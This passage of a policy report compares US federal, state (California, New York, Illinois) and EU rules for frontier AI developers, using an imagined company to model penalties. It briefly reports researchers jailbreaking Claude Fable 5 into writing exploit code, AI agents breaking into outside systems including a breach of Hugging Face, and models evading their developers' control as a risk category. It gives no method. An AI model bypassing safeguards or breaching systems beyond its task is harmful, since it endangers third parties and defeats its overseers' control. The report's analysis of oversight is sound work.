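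Securities law protects investors. Someone who bought shares at an offering price of $80 and sold them at $60 could claim up to $20 a share if the prospectus contained an important false statement, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If an attacker used the company's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could claim nothing under the same law. A company also does not have to tell investors about dangers its models pose to other people if those dangers are unlikely to affect the company's finances.

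### Federal rules, made and unmade

For about fifteen months, the federal government had a rule aimed at frontier development. President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models above 10^26 FLOP. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave, but the model did not have to pass any test. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (Mondaq, 2026), which left developers with no general federal duty to tell the government about the models they were training.

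In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium.

Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so on December 11, 2025, he ordered federal agencies to challenge such laws with powers they already had. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). In March 2026, the White House published a framework for a national AI law that would displace many state laws if Congress passed it. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, criticized the framework for protecting AI companies rather than people.

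The December order also required the FTC to say how Section 5 applies when developers change a model's outputs because of a state law (Inside Privacy, 2026). The agency issued a proposed policy statement in July 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would pursue companies that steer their models' answers toward undisclosed goals, including ideological ones, and away from what users asked for. PPC Land (2026) reports that the commissioners approved the proposal 2 to 0 and that it directly targets Colorado's law, which they thought could force companies into such hidden steering.

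EFF (2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the agency would become a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, which the First Amendment forbids, and that Section 5 cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave a deadline for comments but no date for the policy to take effect, and a policy statement doesn't bind courts. Still, three years after Bedoya cited Section 5 as proof that AI is regulated, the same agency proposed using it against a state's AI regulation.

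In the United States, the duties written specifically for frontier developers are in state laws, such as California's SB 53. If the federal government displaced those laws without replacing them, no law anywhere in the country would specifically address frontier development.

By the spring of 2026, new models had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to worry the White House. *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (Olson, 2026) reported in May that Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI had agreed to give officials early access to new models for national security tests. Olson, a columnist, nevertheless wrote that "if there's one thing that AI is missing right now it's government oversight".

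Trump had planned to sign an order on such testing on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30.

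That order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether its model counts and, if so, may give the government early access.
3. The developer and the government may then choose together which other organizations get the model early.

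All of this is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing models at all, saying that "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the order but said Congress should make the reviews mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

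Section 3(c) of Trump's order limits only what Section 3 authorizes, and Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The Fable 5 order and the delay of GPT-5.6

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organizations working on cyber defense could use it. On June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

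Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the government's order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the most likely legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such notices about chip sales to China, but never one as broad as this. The law also exempts export control decisions from most of the procedures that let Americans comment on an agency's rules beforehand or challenge its decisions in court.

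Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, removing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders couldn't compare it with the government's reasons because the government kept them private.

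The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff to help with testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry that the government could turn off its models at will.

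While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and began with about 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long-term model" (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The general release followed on July 9.

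A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI had not received approval because it didn't need any. That may be legally correct. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen a competitor lose its best product within hours of receiving a letter, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

Both episodes suggest that the government has considerable power over releases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing constrains frontier developers. But no statute or regulation specified in advance what kind of flaw would justify removing a model, what evidence the government needed, or how quickly it had to reconsider. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A predictable process would suit the company, but it would also let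 voters judge whether officials were protecting the public or punishing a company they disliked. Just Security noted that some people suspected punishment, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

### The sandwich shop, item by item

Tegmark's comparison combines several ways a city regulates restaurants. The contrast with the federal treatment of frontier AI looks different for each one.

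| | A sandwich shop in New York City | A frontier developer under federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Needs one from the health department | Needs none to train or release a model, unless the government imposes an export license |
| Inspection | Unannounced visits, against a published code | Government tests if the developer agrees, partly against a classified benchmark |
| Closure | The department can close a shop that endangers health | Commerce can restrict foreigners' access, which in June 2026 took a model away from everyone |
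| Penalties | Fines for breaking the code, even if nobody fell ill | No fine for releasing an unsafe model as such; possible penalties or damages for deception or injury |
| Public notice | A letter grade in the window and results online | No general duty to publish test results or safeguards |

The comparison holds best for permits and inspections. A shop owner can't refuse an inspection, but a developer can legally decline to have its model tested. The agreements under which CAISI, the government's testing center, examines models before release are voluntary (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The comparison also holds for penalties. The city can fine a shop for keeping chicken too warm even if no customer has gotten sick, but no federal agency can fine a developer for careless safeguards that haven't yet caused harm. State frontier laws change some of these answers, most clearly on public notice.

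The comparison with restaurant regulation is out of date when it comes to closures. The Commerce Department cut off access to Fable 5 for hundreds of millions of people faster than most cities could close a restaurant. But a restaurant owner, unlike Fable 5's developer, can read the health code, see the inspector's findings and know what to fix before reopening.

Tegmark's claim that "that's all legal" is also too strong for two of his three products. Under a 1998 federal privacy law, a company that offered an AI girlfriend to 11-year-olds would need their parents' consent to collect the children's data. It would also risk lawsuits like the one that Character Technologies settled. Knowingly helping someone make a biological weapon is a serious federal crime, as is giving terrorists material support. But these crimes depend on what the company knew or intended, so a developer that releases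 a powerful model to everyone, without knowing that one user plans an attack, probably commits neither. Tegmark is most nearly right about his third example, a superintelligent system that its maker can't control, because no federal law sets a standard for how controllable an AI system must be.

The comparison also makes the remedy look easier than it is. An inspector can count rats, and everyone agrees that 18 are too many. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a jailbreak was dangerous at all. Anthropic admitted that the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft measure would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could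 discover it. A law could let regulators inspect models and close down unsafe ones, but until regulators have such a standard, they would have to decide case by case what counts as unsafe.

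## What the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require

Congress has not passed a law for frontier developers, but California, New York and Illinois have. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's will in January 2027, and the main parts of Illinois's will in January 2028. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. None lets the state decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Both features come from a stricter California bill that failed in 2024.

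### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to keep the ability to shut their models down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

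Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the state debate, as Pho recounts in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of the bill's compute threshold thought it would cover both too much and too little. Newsom vetoed the bill. He thought it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by the trade association CCIA.

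In July 2025 Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the "trust but verify" recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Carnegie Endowment notes that bills in New York and Michigan also moved toward transparency and away from liability.

SB 53 then became narrower. A July committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes a version that protected contractors as well as employees who reported dangers, and that let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rule. Neither provision is in the final law. California and New York also dropped a duty to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A September analysis from the California State Assembly attributes the late changes to opponents'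 concerns, while *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but negotiated a replacement, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement omits the prohibition and caps fines at $3 million.

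### What the three laws share

The final laws share much of their wording. The definitions in the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), are nearly identical to those in New York's replacement act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

All three laws apply once a developer starts training a model above the 10^26 threshold. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and most of the duties apply only to large developers. Other developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

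Because the test is revenue, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell would not count as large, however capable its models were. If it also never released a model, it would not have to publish a transparency report, and it would have to report to the state only after a critical safety incident.

"Catastrophic risk" determines what a framework has to cover. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to happen in one of these ways:

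- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight excludes many attacks. If criminals direct a model step by step while it helps them shut down a power grid, the second item doesn't cover the attack, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Yet the danger at issue when the Commerce Department cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was people using a model to find and exploit software flaws. Many developers cover such attacks in their frameworks anyway, but these laws don't clearly require them to.

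The main differences between the laws concern speed, audits and the power to write further rules.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California |
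| What large developers publish | Safety framework, and a transparency report with each release | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report and a summary |
| What goes only to the state | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
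| Whistleblower section | Protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | None | Same group as California |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Power to add requirements by rule | None | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
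| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration in January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |

### One release under all three laws

Suppose a company called Larkspur operates in all three states and had $2 billion in revenue last year. It trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it on March 1, 2028.

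Larkspur has already registered in New York and Illinois, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but doesn't have to include anything about the model's safety.

Larkspur's safety framework is on its website. It covers ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from internal use. The company has to review the framework at least once a year.

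In October 2027, Larkspur's staff begin using the new model to write code. The company does not have to publish anything about this, because a transparency report is due only when the model is released to outsiders. It must send the states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, but New York's office has to agree to any change. In January, Larkspur gives the model to outside testers, which does not count as a release.

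By March 1, Larkspur has to publish a transparency report, which can be part of its system card. The report must include basic information: the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. As a large developer, Larkspur also has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. Illinois requires those summaries in a machine-readable format.

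The company may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. No agency reviews the redactions beforehand. In Illinois, Larkspur's auditor can read the full documents. California's attorney general could probably get them with a subpoena or in a lawsuit, but SB 53 has no procedure for requesting them.

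The states can do little about a framework that lacks detail. Its whole passage on safeguards might read, "We consider our test results and take appropriate measures before release." California and Illinois require a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, and this sentence arguably does that, though leaving a subject out would be a clear violation. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, so its attorney general would have a better case, and the office in the Department of Financial Services could write a rule about how much detail is enough.

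A specific promise is easier to enforce. Suppose the framework commits Larkspur to having outside biologists test every new model. It skips the test to meet its release date and then writes in its transparency report that it followed the framework. Breaking the framework is one violation, and the false statement is another. If all three states sue, win, and get the maximum for each, with the false statement counting as a later violation in New York and Illinois, the penalties are:

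Broken framework: $1 million + $1 million + $1 million = $3 million
False statement: $1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million
Total: $10 million

That is half a percent of Larkspur's yearly revenue. If the company expected the new model to bring in a quarter of that revenue, a month's delay to finish the test would cost it about $42 million in sales. The fines alone would therefore not make it wait, though a court could count more than two violations. Bad publicity might make it wait, and so might lawsuits from investors or people the model had injured, since all three laws leave other legal duties in place.

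In this imaginary case, Larkspur might have avoided even these fines by changing its framework first. The laws let a company revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On their plain wording, Larkspur could drop the promise on February 20, release the untested model on March 1 and publish the revision on March 15. The attorney general could argue that the old promise, still on the website on March 1, was by then misleading. A rule that revisions take effect only on publication would settle the question.

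Suppose that at noon on June 5, Larkspur's staff learn enough to reasonably believe that the model has caused a critical safety incident. Larkspur must report it to New York and Illinois by noon on June 8, and to California by June 20. The definition of such an incident is a separate problem. California told Pho's outlet that the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not qualify.

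The reports are exempt from public records laws. The public instead gets anonymized totals once a year, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier developers, an agency may not be able to publish much more than a count without identifying them.

### What the laws leave out

No state can refuse permission for a release. The registration rules in New York and Illinois make it illegal to operate without a current statement, which is a little like licensing, but the statutes give officials no safety grounds for rejecting a statement. The fine for failing to file one is $1,000 a day, so if Larkspur went a whole year without filing, it would owe each state $365,000 plus its unpaid fees. The laws also don't allow an agency to test a model itself or to order a company to withdraw one.

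The companies also set their own standards. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but it does not require any particular test or safeguard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should also prohibit developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks and let an agency turn good industry practice into binding minimums.

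In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, John Bailey instead considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a general duty of reasonable care, which courts have applied to new technologies for more than a century without a list of approved safeguards. Lawmakers in California and New York considered such a duty or prohibition and chose to do without it.

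Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer can make it read them on the premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

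This would catch Larkspur's skipped biology test. It probably wouldn't help with the vague framework. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, and if the framework contains only a promise of "appropriate measures", the auditor has almost nothing to compare the company's conduct with. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over the framework, and that part of the report could be revealing. But the state may not see all of it, because the act entitles the agency and the attorney general to the report with the developer's redactions. The auditor may be the only outsider who reads it in full.

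The Illinois act doesn't let the agency add requirements as the technology changes. California's Office of Emergency Services can write rules only to recognize equivalent federal ones, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the law may go out of date. The Legislature can amend it fairly easily because hundreds of bills pass each year, but the same text would be much harder to update as a federal law.

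New York's office can adopt rules and consider new reporting or publication requirements. The act's examples include requiring more information after incidents and having developers send their frameworks to the office. New York charges large developers for the cost of the program, so the office does not have to compete with other public services for its budget. Illinois charges a similar fee. New York's law has the most room of the three to become stronger without another vote, but the office cannot set a minimum level of safety.

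All three laws require smaller frontier developers to report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty sections apply only to large developers. A smaller company that hid a deadly incident would break the law but wouldn't face a fine under it. California's attorney general might still sue under the state's general consumer protection law.

### Whom the whistleblower clause protects

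SB 53 protects whistleblowers because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a published document is false. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

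Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed who can use these protections. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition covers Larkspur's safety team, but it doesn't clearly cover an engineer who trains the models and notices something alarming, and even less clearly covers a salesperson who overhears that the company faked a test. The July 2025 version also covered contractors, but the final law does not.

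SB 53 leaves in place Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, and mentions the right of employees outside SB 53's own whistleblower protections to report violations of it. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who tells the government or a supervisor about something they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own framework, so an engineer or a salesperson could report a skipped or faked test.

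So "illusion" is too strong, but the criticism holds for dangers that break no law. Suppose the engineer believes the model could help someone cause a pandemic, and Larkspur has followed its framework to the letter. SB 53 would protect a member of the safety team who reported the danger. The engineer has nothing illegal to report, so Section 1102.5 probably does not help. This will happen more often when a framework is vague, because a company that has promised little will rarely break a promise. The definition in the first draft of a law like this one therefore matters more to the people who work alongside the safety team than to the team itself.

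Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee and also preserves its general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists such provisions among the features that set Illinois apart. But New York's general labor law already protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it is illegal. New York may therefore protect more people on this point than a state with a special section. Neither SB 53 nor Section 1102.5 gives the same protection to someone who goes to a journalist.

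### Implementation by December 2026

Only SB 53 is in force so far, and many of the decisions that will determine its effect are still open. California has yet to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming reports by urgency. Singer, Bateman and colleagues examine these decisions in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026). They call the law a "critical first step" but want better capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

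Since working on that report, Tino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, project adviser Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. The office needs people who understand frontier models, and the companies it oversees are recruiting from the same small group.

It is hard to tell how much SB 53 has changed developers' practices, because the major developers published safety frameworks before it took effect. California's first annual totals of incidents and whistleblower reports are due in January 2027, so there was no official public count of either during the law's first year.

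California's government has already concluded that SB 53 is not enough. After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, and Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on November 18. They include safety standards set by the state, independent testing both during training and before release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, none of which are in SB 53. Newsom has also signed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations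 that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared template as a route to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Near-identical laws are cheaper to comply with than fifty different ones. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws also allow federal rules to take the place of some state duties. In California and New York, a developer can meet its duty to report incidents by complying with a federal rule that the state has recognized as at least equivalent. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires comparable outside audits.

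Congress could also override the state laws without enacting equivalent requirements. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws specifically about AI model development. If Congress passed that draft in mid-2027, Illinois might have to wait until 2030 for its first audit.

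## What the European Union and other governments require

Congress could override the state frontier laws but not the European Union's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. According to the official guidelines that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes, this includes offering a model through an API, which lets customers' software use a model running on the developer's computers. The Act therefore covers the main American developers. Unlike the state laws, it requires them to reduce the risks from their most capable models, and it lets a regulator judge whether they have done enough.

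### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of that part of the EU AI Act, lists four duties for all developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give companies that build products on it enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers that release a model openly, weights included, are exempt from the first two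 duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The definition of systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because the models could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because this definition would be hard to apply to an untested model, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, as guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain. Unlike the state laws, the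 Act has no revenue test.

The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the added duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- monitor, report and address serious incidents
- protect the model adequately against cyberattacks

Because the AI Act imposes a duty to mitigate risk, a company that followed a weak safety framework could violate the Act while complying with SB 53. But the Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable.

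The EU delayed part of the AI Act in 2026, but not its rules for general-purpose models. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in border control, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. The Commission's online text marks the passages that the omnibus changed, and none are in Article 53. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the amendment passed, explained that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Those powers began on schedule on August 2, 2026.

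### The Code of Practice

Most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission endorsed. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

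The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, matters only for models with systemic risk. In outline, a signatory agrees to do the following:

1. Write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office.
2. Consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
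3. Test the model and estimate how serious each risk is.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria set out in the framework.
5. Continue developing, selling or using the model only if they are.
6. Send the AI Office a detailed report on the model when putting it on the market.
7. Keep monitoring the model, and report serious incidents.

The second step covers cyberattacks that people direct closely, which the American state laws probably leave out. In the fourth step, as in those laws, the company writes its own criteria. This is a weakness, but the AI Office can at least see the company's reasoning and challenge it.

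The code also sets deadlines for incident reports, whereas the Act only forbids undue delay. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. Updates are due every four weeks until the company has resolved the problem, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

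A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither the code nor an official European standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta could, for example, use its own method for deciding when a cyberattack risk is acceptable, but it would have to persuade the Commission that the method was good enough, and it might find out only later that the Commission disagreed. A signatory has less freedom but somewhat more certainty, because it mostly has to show that it did what the code describes.

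### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Most of what a developer discloses under these rules never reaches the public.

| Information | AI Office | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | On request | A version written for them | No |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework and model report, from signatories | Yes | No special access | A summary, if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
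| Serious incident reports | Yes | No | No |

California's approach is close to the reverse. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, but gives the state much less confidential detail about their models. Europeans get more from the two laws together than from the AI Act alone, because they can read the published frameworks online and their regulator can ask for evidence.

The training summary covers a subject that the state frontier laws leave out, and on which Wan and colleagues found companies especially secretive. But compliance has been poor. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, from August 2026, reported that many developers had published only sketchy information about their training data, or none. That month the Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules, choosing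 developers that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could ask developers to comply but could not punish them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, require access to a model for testing, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. An implementing regulation in force since August 10 covers how developers must give access for testing and how the Commission conducts cases that may lead to a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

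The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Take Larkspur, the imaginary developer with $2 billion in revenue that skipped a biology test to avoid a month's delay:

0.03 × $2 billion = $60 million

That is six times the $10 million it risked under the three state laws, and more than the $42 million in sales that the delay would have cost. But Larkspur might not get caught, or might get a smaller fine. If it cared only about money and the full fine was the only penalty it faced, it would run the test only if it thought the chance of that fine was above

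$42 million / $60 million = 70 percent

The threat of ordering a model off the European market probably gives the European Commission more leverage than a fine, because withdrawal could cost the developer far more. The Commerce Department's order gave it similar leverage over Anthropic in June.

The Commission has used its powers cautiously so far. Before August, it discussed compliance with developers in what it calls technical dialogues, and it still prefers to start with those. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave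 outside testers, and how they monitored use after release. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can then face a fine.

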